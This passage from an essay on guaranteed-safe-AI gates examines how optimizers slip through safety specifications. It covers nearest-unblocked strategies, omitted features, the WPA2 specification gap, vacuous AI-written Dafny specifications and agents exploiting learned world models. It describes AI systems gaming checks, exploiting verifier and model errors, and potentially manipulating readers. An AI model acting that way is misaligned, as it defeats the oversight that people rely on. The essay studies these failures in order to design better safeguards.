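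A gate therefore redirects a search toward harm only if some harmful plan passes and the proposer favours that plan over the harmless ones. The proposer might favour it because harmful plans happen to do well on an ordinary objective, such as low cost, or because it intends harm. A proposer that intended harm and could recognise the 10 harmful plans would submit one of them even if all 10 were expensive.

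### The nearest unblocked strategy

We have reason to expect that harmful plans will often score well. For example, keeping spare power available for a hospital costs money, so if the specification doesn't mention the hospital, a plan that cuts it off will rank higher than an otherwise identical plan that protects it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a general version of this problem in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If a search finds that X is the best option and someone forbids X, the next best option is often very similar to X but just outside the ban.

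Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it gets more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and they penalise every drug on the official list. It then looks into inventing a new drug. After a broader ban on forcing drugs on people, it plans to build a separate machine that administers heroin, then to pay humans to do so, and then to run advertisements for heroin. Each patch appears to work until the AI becomes capable enough to find a way around it.

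Arbital gives three conditions for this to happen:

- The AI chooses actions for their consequences, or searches in some other way that would also turn up a close substitute for a forbidden option.
- There are too many possible options for people to be sure that they have described all the relevant substitutes. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition, because anyone can list every square.
- The AI doesn't have a complete definition of what people value.

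A maximizer that plans for a power grid or an economy could easily meet all three. But unlike a list of penalties, a gate rejects any plan that lacks evidence of safety, so the proposer can't get a plan through just by inventing a method that nobody has banned. If the specification is that nobody may receive heroin, a sound verifier with a good enough world model would reject the separate machine, the paid humans and the advertisements, because all of them lead to someone receiving heroin.

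The same specification would allow cocaine, because a gate can cover unforeseen methods but only the outcomes its specification describes. Yudkowsky concludes that AI should work within a set of approved strategies, rather than among all conceivable strategies minus a blacklist. A gate meets this standard in one sense, because it blocks unverified plans by default. But if its specification is a list of forbidden harms, plans that cause harms missing from the list can still pass.

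Patching the specification may also achieve less than it seems to. Suppose engineers find the 10 harmful plans and amend the specification to exclude them. The gate now makes no mistakes among the original million plans. A more capable proposer might come up with a billion. If the gate makes mistakes on the new plans at its original rate, almost 10,000 harmful ones will pass.

In a comment on the Arbital page, a commenter named Paul agrees with the basic reasoning but doubts that anyone would build a system to maximize X subject to a few ad hoc exclusions, "because that looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky suspects that advanced systems will end up maximizing over a rich set of options anyway. A maximizer behind a gate is close to the design Paul considers hopeless. The main difference is that its exclusions are supposed to come from a carefully audited specification, so resolving the dispute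 depends on how complete that specification can be.

### What happens to features that nobody mentions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes a related argument using a mathematical model in which people care about several features of the world, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. The features compete for limited resources. If the AI can lower an omitted feature and use the freed resources to raise an included one, its score goes up, so it has an incentive to continue until every omitted feature is as low as it can go.

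This may not be a disaster if the lowest possible level is tolerable. Their main theorem identifies when it is a disaster. For any level of human utility, however low, optimizing the incomplete objective eventually takes people to that level or below, under these assumptions:

- All the features draw on the same limited resources, and people always prefer more of each feature.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of possible states above any given level of utility is compact.) This holds, for example, under a suitable form of diminishing returns to each feature.
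- The objective never changes, and the AI pursues it as far as the resources allow.
- At least one unmentioned feature can fall low enough.

One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality.

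Suppose each feature starts at 5 and can't fall below 0. Total utility is 20, the most the resources allow. A maximizer cuts diversity and well-being to 0 so it can raise revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while total utility falls from 20 to 14.1. Utility can't fall without limit here because the unmentioned features can't go below 0.

Adding a gate to this model means setting minimum levels. If the gate requires diversity to be at least 4, well-being still falls to 0, but total utility is 17.0 instead of 14.1. If it requires both diversity and well-being to be at least 4, total utility is 19.7, nearly the maximum. In these cases the gate greatly restricts the damage, even though the maximizer searches just as hard.

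But protecting one feature can also shift the damage to another. Suppose the AI only needs revenue and engagement to total 12, and takes the necessary resources equally from diversity and well-being, leaving both at about 3.7. If a gate then requires diversity to be at least 4.5, the AI has to take more from well-being, which falls to 2.8. The gate slightly lowers total utility, from 19.5 to 19.3. It redirects the damage even though the AI never tries to get around the rule.

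The theorem also applies to this kind of gate, because it holds for any minimum levels of the other features. If one feature is missing from both the objective and the specification, and can fall far enough, minimum levels for all the others won't prevent an arbitrarily bad outcome.

The assumptions leave some ways to avoid this result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the AI has to leave every unmentioned feature unchanged, any increase in its score is an increase in human utility, but they consider it difficult to do this for a large and unknown set of features. Dalrymple's proposed specification, which compares an AI's actions with doing nothing, has a similar aim, but it only protects people from what its definition of harm covers. People can also revise the objective as they go, which reliably improves outcomes if the AI doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster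 than people can respond.

A more recent theorem, from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), depends less on competition for resources. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that maximizes a fixed, outcome-based objective causes a catastrophe, while random or simple behavior is safe. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acts at random, it probably won't write a change that its human colleagues accept, so it can't do much harm.

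Marklund and colleagues measure how much information about human preferences an objective contains, and conclude that a safe objective would need an impractically large amount. They also show that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount can produce valuable results without catastrophe. This matches the table above, where a moderate number of draws gives most of the benefit with a small fraction of the worst-case risk.

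The theorem doesn't fully cover gates, because a gate can reject a plan for lack of proof, whatever the plan's outcome would have been. A short specification could be enough if it allows very little. If it has to allow most useful plans and exclude every catastrophic one, it may have to contain as much information about human preferences as a safe objective would.

### When a gate restricts even a maximizer

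If no harmful plan can pass, the best-scoring accepted plan is harmless, however hard the proposer searched and whatever its objective. Every number in the table becomes zero. A quantilizer's guarantee, by contrast, gets weaker as q gets smaller. The gate's guarantee is the main theoretical argument that a gate can restrict a search instead of redirecting it.

This requires both soundness and the absence of any specification gap or model gap that a harmful plan could use. Engineers can sometimes eliminate such gaps in a small, closed domain. The packet filters in Necula and Lee's work could do only a few kinds of harm to the computer's memory, and the safety policy covered them. With grids and economies, it is much harder to know that no gap remains.

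The best gate also depends on the proposer. Suppose one gate accepts 100,000 plans, 10 of them harmful, and another accepts 1,000 plans, none of them harmful. Someone with a random proposer might prefer the first, since a 1 in 10,000 risk could be acceptable in return for 100 times as many options. Someone with a maximizer should prefer the second, even though it refuses far more safe plans, because even one harmful plan that gets through could be the one the maximizer picks.

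This favours specifications that forbid more than safety requires. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for safety, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. They say such conditions bring their own difficulties. One obvious difficulty is that a grid controller has to influence the outside world to be useful.

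### Does a bounded specification relieve the pressure?

Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure", so they rule out specifications that score the state of the world without an upper bound.

The pressure to keep raising a probability stops only if there is a pass mark, such as 0.9999, and no reward for exceeding it. An upper bound alone isn't enough. A probability can never exceed 1, but the car-painting AI still had a reason to keep raising it. A gate has a pass mark, so the argument works on this point.

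But if extra safety costs money, a maximizer will give up any safety above the pass mark. The simulated aircraft described earlier did this when the gate let them fly much closer together than their backup system would have. A small error in the pass mark could then affect most of the plans that run, because most of them will only just pass.

The bigger problem is the proposer's other objective, which the safety specification doesn't bound. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a data-centre AI trained for "optimal allocation within economic, legal, and security constraints". The AI may be able to satisfy the constraints completely, but a slightly more efficient allocation could always exist. It therefore has a reason to keep searching through the allocations that pass, and it will favour any wrongly accepted allocation that improves efficiency.

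Some tasks avoid this problem. In another of their examples, an AI translates a program from one language to another, and the specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. A correct translation completes the task, so the proposer needs no other objective. If the developers also ask for the fastest possible program, the problem returns.

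Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even in a bounded specification, a proxy for harm may track real harm well in ordinary situations and still fail when a system optimizes against it. They therefore say that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially if the AI is a strong planner.

Engineers could set a minimum standard for performance too. For the grid, the specification could require that no line exceed its rating and that the hour's costs stay below some amount. Any plan that meets both requirements is good enough, so the proposer can stop at the first one it finds. This would work only if the proposer does stop there, which a separate set of methods tries to ensure.

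Even then, a demanding performance requirement has much the same effect as a search. Suppose the 10 harmful plans are again the cheapest of the 100,000 that pass the safety check. If only 1,000 plans meet the cost limit, a random choice among them is harmful 1 time in 100. If only 10 meet it, the choice is certain to be harmful, although nothing in the system is a maximizer. In effect, the cost limit turns a random proposer into a quantilizer. If a fraction q of the safe-looking plans meet the limit, the risk is at most 1/q times what it was before. A limit that half of them meet would at most double the risk, to 1 in 5,000.

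## Can a plan satisfy the safety specification and still do harm?

A plan can satisfy the specification and still cause a harm that the specification doesn't rule out, even if the proof is correct and the world model is perfect. A stronger search is more likely to find such a plan, but only if the specification has a gap.

### How gaps arise

In the simplest case, a plan causes a harm that nobody listed in the specification. For example, a specification that covers only line ratings would allow a plan that cuts power to a hospital. Often the people who would have thought of the harm didn't help write the specification. Dalrymple's ARIA thesis treats this as a substantial risk, because a method for making AI obey arbitrary specifications also works for specifications that ignore some of the people affected. ARIA therefore set aside part of the programme for social scientists, who study how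 groups can agree on acceptable risks.

A plan can also satisfy the specification and still do harm when the specification uses an imperfect proxy for harm. "Harm" is vague, and people disagree about borderline cases, so engineers specify something they can measure. Suppose a grid specification says that no home may lose power for more than an hour at a time. In ordinary operation this rule protects people fairly well, because outages are rare and most homes can cope with a short one. But if cutting off a district saves money, a maximizer could meet the specification by cutting it off for 59 minutes, restoring power for one minute, and repeating this all night.

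Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the AI is a strong planner. So a specification that is good enough for this year's proposer can be too loose for a stronger one next year. They also rank specifications from level 0 to level 7. At level 3, people write limited safety properties by hand. Level 4 uses neural networks to define concepts that are hard for people to define, which covers more harms but makes the networks' mistakes part of the definition of safety. At level 7, the specification would encode everything people might want in every context.

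A specification can also cover too short a period. Suppose a plan covers the hour from 3 pm to 4 pm, a battery holds 100 megawatt-hours, and the evening peak will need 60 of them. The plan sells 90 while the price is high. Every power line stays within its rating until 4 pm, but only 10 megawatt-hours remain and part of the city goes dark at 6 pm. If the proposer's score also ends at 4 pm, energy left in the battery adds nothing to the score, so a maximizer will tend to empty the battery. ARIA's thesis aims for guarantees over a limited period, so engineers following it would routinely have to deal with this problem.

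### Harm compared with doing nothing

ARIA's proposed specification counts a person as harmed by the AI only if they "would not have been harmed if the AI did nothing". It therefore doesn't count a person who would have been harmed anyway, even if the AI's plan harms them more severely.

| Situation | If the AI does nothing | If the AI acts | Does it count against the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI cuts off a village to save money | The village has power | The village has no power | Yes |
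| The AI could cheaply protect a village from a storm, but doesn't | No power | No power | No |
| The AI turns a village's one-hour outage into a two-day outage | Harmed | Harmed more | No, if "harmed" is a yes-or-no matter |
| The AI halves the number of people hurt in outages, but hurts one person who would have been fine | Many people hurt | Half as many hurt | Yes |
| The whole region has come to depend on the AI, which cuts off one town | No power anywhere | No power in one town | No |

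Engineers could fix the problem in the two-day outage case by measuring degrees of harm. The row about halving injuries shows the opposite problem, where the specification may reject a plan that nearly everyone would want. Almost any intervention in a large population changes who gets hurt, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of hurting anybody new could be very hard to meet.

The last row is the most worrying. On the day a grid operator installs the AI, human dispatchers take over if it does nothing, so the comparison sets a strict standard. Ten years later the dispatchers may have retired, and the grid blacks out if the AI does nothing. Almost everyone is harmed in the do-nothing run, so almost no harm counts against the AI. The specification gets weaker as the AI becomes more important, even though nobody has edited it. Engineers could instead compare the AI with a fixed procedure,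 such as the way dispatchers used to run the grid, but they would have to maintain a credible model of a procedure nobody uses any more.

### What the proofs about WPA2 left out

WPA2 is the security protocol that most protected Wi-Fi networks used in the 2000s and 2010s. When a laptop joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to confirm that both have the password and to create a new key for encrypting their traffic.

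Researchers had proved that the handshake keeps this key secret and confirms who is on each side, and others had proved the encryption secure. Vanhoef (2017) noted in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that nobody had found an attack on the handshake in more than a decade, apart from guessing the password.

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then showed that someone within radio range could still read some of the traffic. The problem was in a gap between what the two proofs covered. After the handshake, a device has to install the key, which means starting to encrypt with it. The proofs about the handshake didn't model this step, so they didn't require a device to install each key only once. But the encryption relied on counters that must never repeat under the same key, and reinstalling the key reset them. The key stayed secret, as had been proved, but that was no longer enough to protect the messages.

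Vanhoef found the weakness by accident while finishing a different paper. He was rereading code he had read many times when he noticed the instruction that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. The fault was in the Wi-Fi standard itself, so a device could follow the standard correctly and still be vulnerable.

Users wanted to keep strangers from reading their traffic, and "the key stays secret" was a proxy for that. The formal models also had no step for installing a key, which is a model gap, so one oversight can produce both kinds of gap.

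Software updates fixed the problem by making devices install each key only once. Proving that the fix worked took longer, partly because the standard is more than three thousand pages long. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, published in 2020, presented the first model detailed enough to show the weakness. It covers the handshakes, the encryption, a sleep mode and how they interact. The weakness appears when the countermeasures are left out of the model, and the researchers proved that certain countermeasures keep the keys secret. Formal methods worked well for the missing requirement once someone had noticed it, but the earlier proofs did not show that it was missing.

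Other verified systems have had similar faults. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes a study of three formally verified distributed systems, in which researchers disabled the removal of duplicate requests with a small patch and the broken system still passed verification. A tool called IronSpec later found ten specification bugs that each let an incorrect program pass. The bugs were in six systems written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

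### How good are specifications written by AI?

In ARIA's design, AI would draft many of the specifications and people would review them. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, explains why this is difficult even for a short program. If someone asks for a function that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, they might want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. A verifier can prove that a program matches either interpretation, but only the user knows which is right.

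Lahiri proposes testing whether a specification accepts correct outputs and rejects deliberately corrupted ones. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong".

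Several papers have measured how common such problems are. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) manually inspected a sample of AI-written programs that had passed verification, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from their originals. In Dafny, the models responded to weak specifications with trivial programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites a score of 52.3% for the specifications that OpenAI's o3 (2025) wrote for 189 tasks. In *AxDafny* (2026), a language model reviewed 250 model-assisted specifications and flagged 14 (5.6%) as not matching the problem. One was supposed to describe a set of chosen objects but allowed the same object twice. The researchers corrected all 14.

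Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (*Verified but Vacuous*, 2026) found a much larger gap. When they ran an existing method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks, the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what the result must satisfy. For those programs, the verifier had confirmed properties such as eventually stopping, but not that the program gives the right answer in general. Only 1.9% had a postcondition tied to a definition in a separate specification.

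These numbers show that we may learn little from hearing that a program is "verified." They don't show that Opus is bad at writing specifications, since it was following a prompt whose example had no postcondition. A postcondition can also be meaningful without referring to a separate file. Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, which requires every program to have a postcondition tied to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. They treat these failures as a rough measure of how well the specifications match the requests, since something else could have caused some of them.

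This becomes harder when the AI can see a flawed program while it writes the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a programming problem and a C program that might or might not solve it. The 1,403 programs included 903 wrong ones written by people. A faithful specification should make a wrong program fail verification, but some of the models' specifications let wrong programs pass.

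Some of these specifications were too weak to expose the bug. In other cases, seeing the program led the model to describe what the program did instead of what the program should have done. A gate could have the same problem if the AI that drafts the specification sees the proposer's plan first. Writing the specification before the plan, as in ARIA's thesis, would help.

The studies show that passing verification is poor evidence that the specification was right, but we can't use these percentages to predict how accurate ARIA's specifications would be. Short programs with known answers are much easier to specify than a power grid, but ARIA plans to audit its specifications far more carefully than most researchers audit a benchmark.

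### Can engineers close the gaps?

One of Ammann's replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is that a specification doesn't have to capture human values. It can define which states the system may enter, while a separate specification covers performance. This makes the task much easier. People with very different values can agree that no power line should exceed its rating. A rule for a whole system can also be simpler than rules for its parts, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. Engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car even if they can't define what it means to recognise every object correctly.

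But a list of forbidden states has to include every serious harm the proposer could cause, and the theorem on omitted features shows how much damage one missing item can do. The WPA2 proofs sensibly ruled out states in which an attacker learns the key, but that wasn't enough to rule out every serious attack.

A list of permitted states is safer than a list of forbidden ones. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Steve Omohundro suggests that DNA synthesis machines should make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. If the board forgets a harmless sequence, someone loses a useful product, but a harmful sequence that nobody thought of stays blocked. However, people have to approve each item in advance, which rules out many of the unexpected plans that make a powerful proposer valuable.

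Ammann also suggests checking only whether a backup controller could still bring the system back to safety, as in the black-box simplex architecture. This works for the battery only if "safe" includes keeping the city supplied. No backup controller can meet the evening peak with 10 megawatt-hours, so the gate would then refuse to sell the other 90. If "safe" refers only to line ratings, the backup controller can recover by cutting off the city, so the gate would allow the sale. Checking for recovery helps when the time horizon is short, but it doesn't catch harms that the definition of safety leaves out.

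Ammann also suggests having narrow AI systems search for surprising consequences of a specification, and this suggestion has the best evidence behind it. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), a study of 110 programs, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote postconditions that passed verification but were too weak. Tests with deliberately wrong answers exposed the weak postconditions, and the model could then try again.

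People can help too. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which finds inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. Wang and colleagues had a model work out the requirements before seeing the program, then refine its specification with feedback from an AI judge, but this didn't fully solve the problem.

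These methods are also tested mostly against ordinary mistakes. Lahiri wants the deliberately wrong outputs to resemble errors that people and AI systems actually make. That is sensible for checking software, but a maximizer's plan may not resemble any of those errors. The system looking for counterexamples may have to search about as hard as a strong proposer to find the same gaps, and it's unclear whether a narrow AI could. Someone also has to recognise that a counterexample is harmful, which is easy for a wrong sum and much harder for a ten-year plan for an economy.

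Finally, Ammann argues that an explicit specification is open to audit, since anyone can read it and object. By contrast, when developers train an AI on a written list of principles, it is less clear how the principles affect what the AI does. Ammann admits that openness isn't enough to close the gap, and the evidence supports this. The WPA2 standard was in use for more than a decade before anyone noticed the missing requirement, and expert reviewers approved the specification that an empty list satisfies. It seems easier to judge written requirements than to notice a missing one. Openness probably helps most after someone finds a missing requirement, because everyone can then see what the correction covers.

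### Specifying harm to human minds

Ammann says guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems so capable that they may be unsafe to talk to, because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on the essay asked how anyone would write a specification that rules out such exploitation, or produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology".

A ban on false statements wouldn't prevent a plan from misleading people, because carefully chosen true statements can also mislead. A ban on manipulation would need a formal definition of how manipulating someone differs from informing them. And if the world model allows for everything a person might do after reading a message, it has to include the possibility that they switch off the gate, so the verifier would reject nearly every message.

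Another commenter proposed avoiding psychological modelling altogether by assuming that a message of fewer than N bits can't seriously harm anyone's mind, and limiting how much the AI can communicate. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ammann's essay describes a suitable case, in which a proof shows that a problem has only one acceptable solution. The AI can then either give that solution or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit, so people could use the system up to N times.

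The same commenter saw many difficulties, including that nobody knows a safe value of N and that a thousand hostile bits in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand over a year. An AI's response time can also carry information. Drugs and diseases affect minds without any message, so other checks would have to cover them.

The limit is also very tight for realistic plans. A schedule that sets 100 power stations to one of ten levels for each of 24 hours contains 2,400 choices, or about 8,000 bits. Unless someone can prove that only one schedule is acceptable, the proposer has a lot of freedom to choose what its readers see.

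Ammann doesn't claim to solve this for every kind of AI. The essay calls chatbots a poor fit, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do. The commenter who raised the objection asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be left. Another critic complained that supporters leave out natural language when arguing that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI when arguing that it is important.

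The objection is strong against a gate for any AI that advises people, but it matters much less for a controller that sends its output straight to switches no one is watching. However, Ammann's examples of a good fit include managing research and development, where the AI would often produce plans for people to read.

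## Can a plan exploit errors in the world model or the checking software?

Even if a specification covers every harm people care about, a harmful plan can pass if the world model mispredicts the plan's effects or the checking software has a bug.

### Proofs about a model

Andrew Dickson, who criticised guaranteed safe AI in 2024, objects that a proof is about symbols, not the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's prediction that any guarantees will cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. One of Dickson's examples is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the lander would land safely, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop its computer.

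Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a software testing tool with about a million users, makes a similar argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Formal methods involve the properties people want, a specification of what the system does, the implementation that does it, and reality, and each gap between these is hard to close. Hatfield-Dodds says adding a world model and a verifier doesn't solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit", and someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

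But moving a problem helps if doing so makes it easier to solve. Without a gate, grid operators would have to trust a neural network that nobody understands. With the certificate from the earlier example, they have to trust that changes in demand never push the flow by more than 1 megawatt a minute, which they can measure. For a plan that affects a whole economy, the new problem may be as hard as the old one.

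Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but an explicit assumption can still be wrong. They also argue that an AI is most dangerous if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because an AI only has to predict what happens along the path it has chosen and can correct its course on the way, while a verifier has to cover every path that might lead to harm, ideally using a model people can audit.

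### Accurate without being exact

Ammann's main answer to Dickson is that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees. That prediction is correct if the machine never gets that hot, and it may be all the safety proof needs.

Using a set of probability distributions extends this idea to uncertain events. In the grid example, the set M contains every distribution in which demand never changes the flow by more than 1 megawatt a minute. If M contains the real behaviour of the grid, m\*, and a plan has at least a 0.9999 probability of being safe under every distribution in M, then the plan has at least that probability of being safe in reality.

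This argument holds however the proposer chose the plan. As long as m\* is in M, even a maximizer that searches every plan that passes will not find one that breaks the guarantee. The same approach answers Dickson's worry that a guarantee needs complete data about the starting state, because M can include every starting state that fits the measurements.

The model can also leave out detail. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The simplification was useful, since the robot beat most human players, but it was not sound, because nobody had certified how large the error could be.

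Making the model sound rules out some useful plans. In the grid example, the simple certificate allows the controller to adjust the flow by up to 1 megawatt a minute. If the model covered disturbances of up to 1.5 instead of 1, that limit would fall to 0.5, and at 2 the controller could make no adjustment. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound models can be narrow enough to be useful.

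The two sides disagree sharply about biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a simulation of an entire human body. Ammann would ask only whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. This would require checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the full scheme is too hard for now. It is still more feasible than simulating a whole body, which is impossible, but it covers only harm that depends on the virus entering cells.

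Engineers can also change the world to fit the model. Steve Omohundro, answering Hatfield-Dodds, points to chip designers, who follow design rules so that their chips behave as the models predict. A grid operator could install a battery that absorbs any swing above 1 megawatt, which would make the assumption about demand true for as long as the battery worked.

### Does the error rate stay fixed?

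The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues gives a lower bound on the probability that a plan is safe even when the model may be wrong, where ε is the chance of a model error at each step and n is the number of steps. If ε is 0.0001, the bound for a plan proved safe for 1,000 steps is about 90%.

That number is reliable only if ε is a limit for every state and every action, because then no choice of plan can raise it. But engineers will often estimate ε from past operation, which gives an average over the situations past operators encountered. A new proposer may encounter different ones.

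Suppose the model is wrong only when two particular lines are both heavily loaded, and under human dispatchers this happens one minute in 10,000. An AI might load both lines more often, perhaps because the model understates the cost of doing so. If it does this one minute in 100, then ε is 0.01 for its plan, and the 90% falls to about 0.004%. The AI can do this without knowing that the model is wrong, by preferring plans that look good in the model, since some of them look good because of the error.

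*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. It proves that, apart from trivial cases, every imperfect model is exploitable if the proposer can vary its policy slightly in any direction. This holds even if the proposer considers only nearly optimal policies.

The same paper calculates how far ahead one can safely plan with an imperfect model. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the model's probability for any event one step ahead and the event's true probability, and let each step earn between 0 and 1 point. If δ is 0.0001 and rewards count for only about 101 steps ahead, the model cannot score policy A more than 1 point above policy B when B is actually more than 1 point better than A. If δ is four times as large, this safe horizon falls to 51 steps.

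The theorem is about ranking policies, which a gate doesn't do. A model that overapproximates reality may rank safe plans poorly and still never lead the gate to approve an unsafe one. So the theorem applies more to the proposer's search than to a sound verifier, though it also applies to a verifier that relies on a single best guess about the world.

### How a maximizer uses up a safety margin

The grid model, x′ = 0.9x + u + w, assumes that the disturbance w is never larger than 1. Suppose the true limit is 1.2, and the flow must still stay within 20 megawatts of its schedule. The table shows how far the flow could drift if the controller and the disturbance both kept pushing it in the same direction.

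| Controller's adjustment u | Limit of drift in the model | Limit of drift in reality | Largest disturbance it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 17 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

The verifier would approve all three controllers. The one that uses 0.5 stays below 17 in reality, because it leaves 5 megawatts unused and the model error takes up only 2 of them. The one that always uses its full allowance leaves no margin for the error, so if it starts on schedule, it could leave the safe range after 23 minutes.

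A maximizer is likely to use its full allowance, because every unused megawatt is a missed saving. An ordinary controller might have been safe despite the faulty model, only because nothing in its design favored operating near the limit.

The failure usually requires a steady push, such as rising demand on a cold evening. If the disturbances were independent from minute to minute, they would mostly cancel out, and even the controller that always pushes by 1 would hover around 10. The controller's strategy can also make its pushes coincide with the disturbances. If strong wind both lowers the price of power and disturbs the flow, the controller will buy most when the disturbance is largest.

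A maximizer will use up any margin left to its discretion, but engineers can protect the margin by building it into the model so that the gate enforces it. If they set the model's limit at 1.2, the largest adjustment that passes is 0.8, and the flow stays within 20 even if the controller makes that full adjustment.

### Agents trained inside learned simulators

The clearest experiments on model errors involve AI systems that learn or plan inside a neural-network simulator. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained such a simulator on 10,000 rounds of random play in a version of the video game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs. They then trained an agent entirely inside the simulator. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

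They also varied how random the simulator was. Scores are the average number of time steps survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Randomness setting | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the agents with nearly perfect scores in the simulator had learned nothing useful. This wasn't all due to clever exploitation, because at the lowest randomness setting the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to dodge. More randomness made the simulator harder to exploit because the agent had to cope with many possible futures, which is much the same reason that overapproximation helps. Too much randomness made the task too hard to learn well.

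Ha and Schmidhuber add that their agent could read the simulator's internal state, which made errors easier to find. A proposer that must write proofs about a world model also needs access to that model.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how the length of a search affects the plans it finds. In one of their tasks, a planner has to steer through a door between two rooms. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that look best in a learned world model, samples new ones near those, and repeats. The researchers carried out the current plan after every round. The plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while their predicted results kept improving.

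In 7 of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other 6, it failed on at most 8%. Some of the bad plans used actions more extreme than any in the training data, but banning such actions only partly helped. In a robot-arm task, the ban didn't change how often the final plan failed on problems that an earlier plan had solved, because the bad plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

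Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, found directly that a world model's error rate depends on the policy. Kieto trained a model of a game in which two teams of five destroy each other's towers. On games like those in its training data, the model predicted about the right number of fallen towers. On games played by a policy that had trained inside such models, it predicted 1.79 times the real number. Retraining the model on that policy's own games brought the prediction to within 16% of the real number.

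Making a world model more accurate doesn't always help, either. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained walking policies in simulators of a four-legged robot that had been learned from data containing no falls. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of episodes in the learned simulators, but in all 80 test episodes in a conventional physics simulator. Singh then fine-tuned 18 copies of a published simulator on new data. All 18 predicted more accurately one and eight steps ahead, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed. An audit that only compares short-range predictions with recorded data could approve such a model.

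Some evidence suggests that plans don't always exploit errors in the world model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual results on one simulated control task, probably because its planner looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. Engineers can also search for errors before a planner exploits them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats training a simulator as a game against an opponent that looks for the policy whose real and predicted results differ most.

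All these simulators would be at level 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models, below the levels ARIA is aiming for. None was meant to allow for everything the real system could do. The experiments show that a search can exploit the errors in a model that is right on average, which is a strong reason not to build a gate on one. They don't show that a search can do the same to a sound model.

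### How verified software has held up

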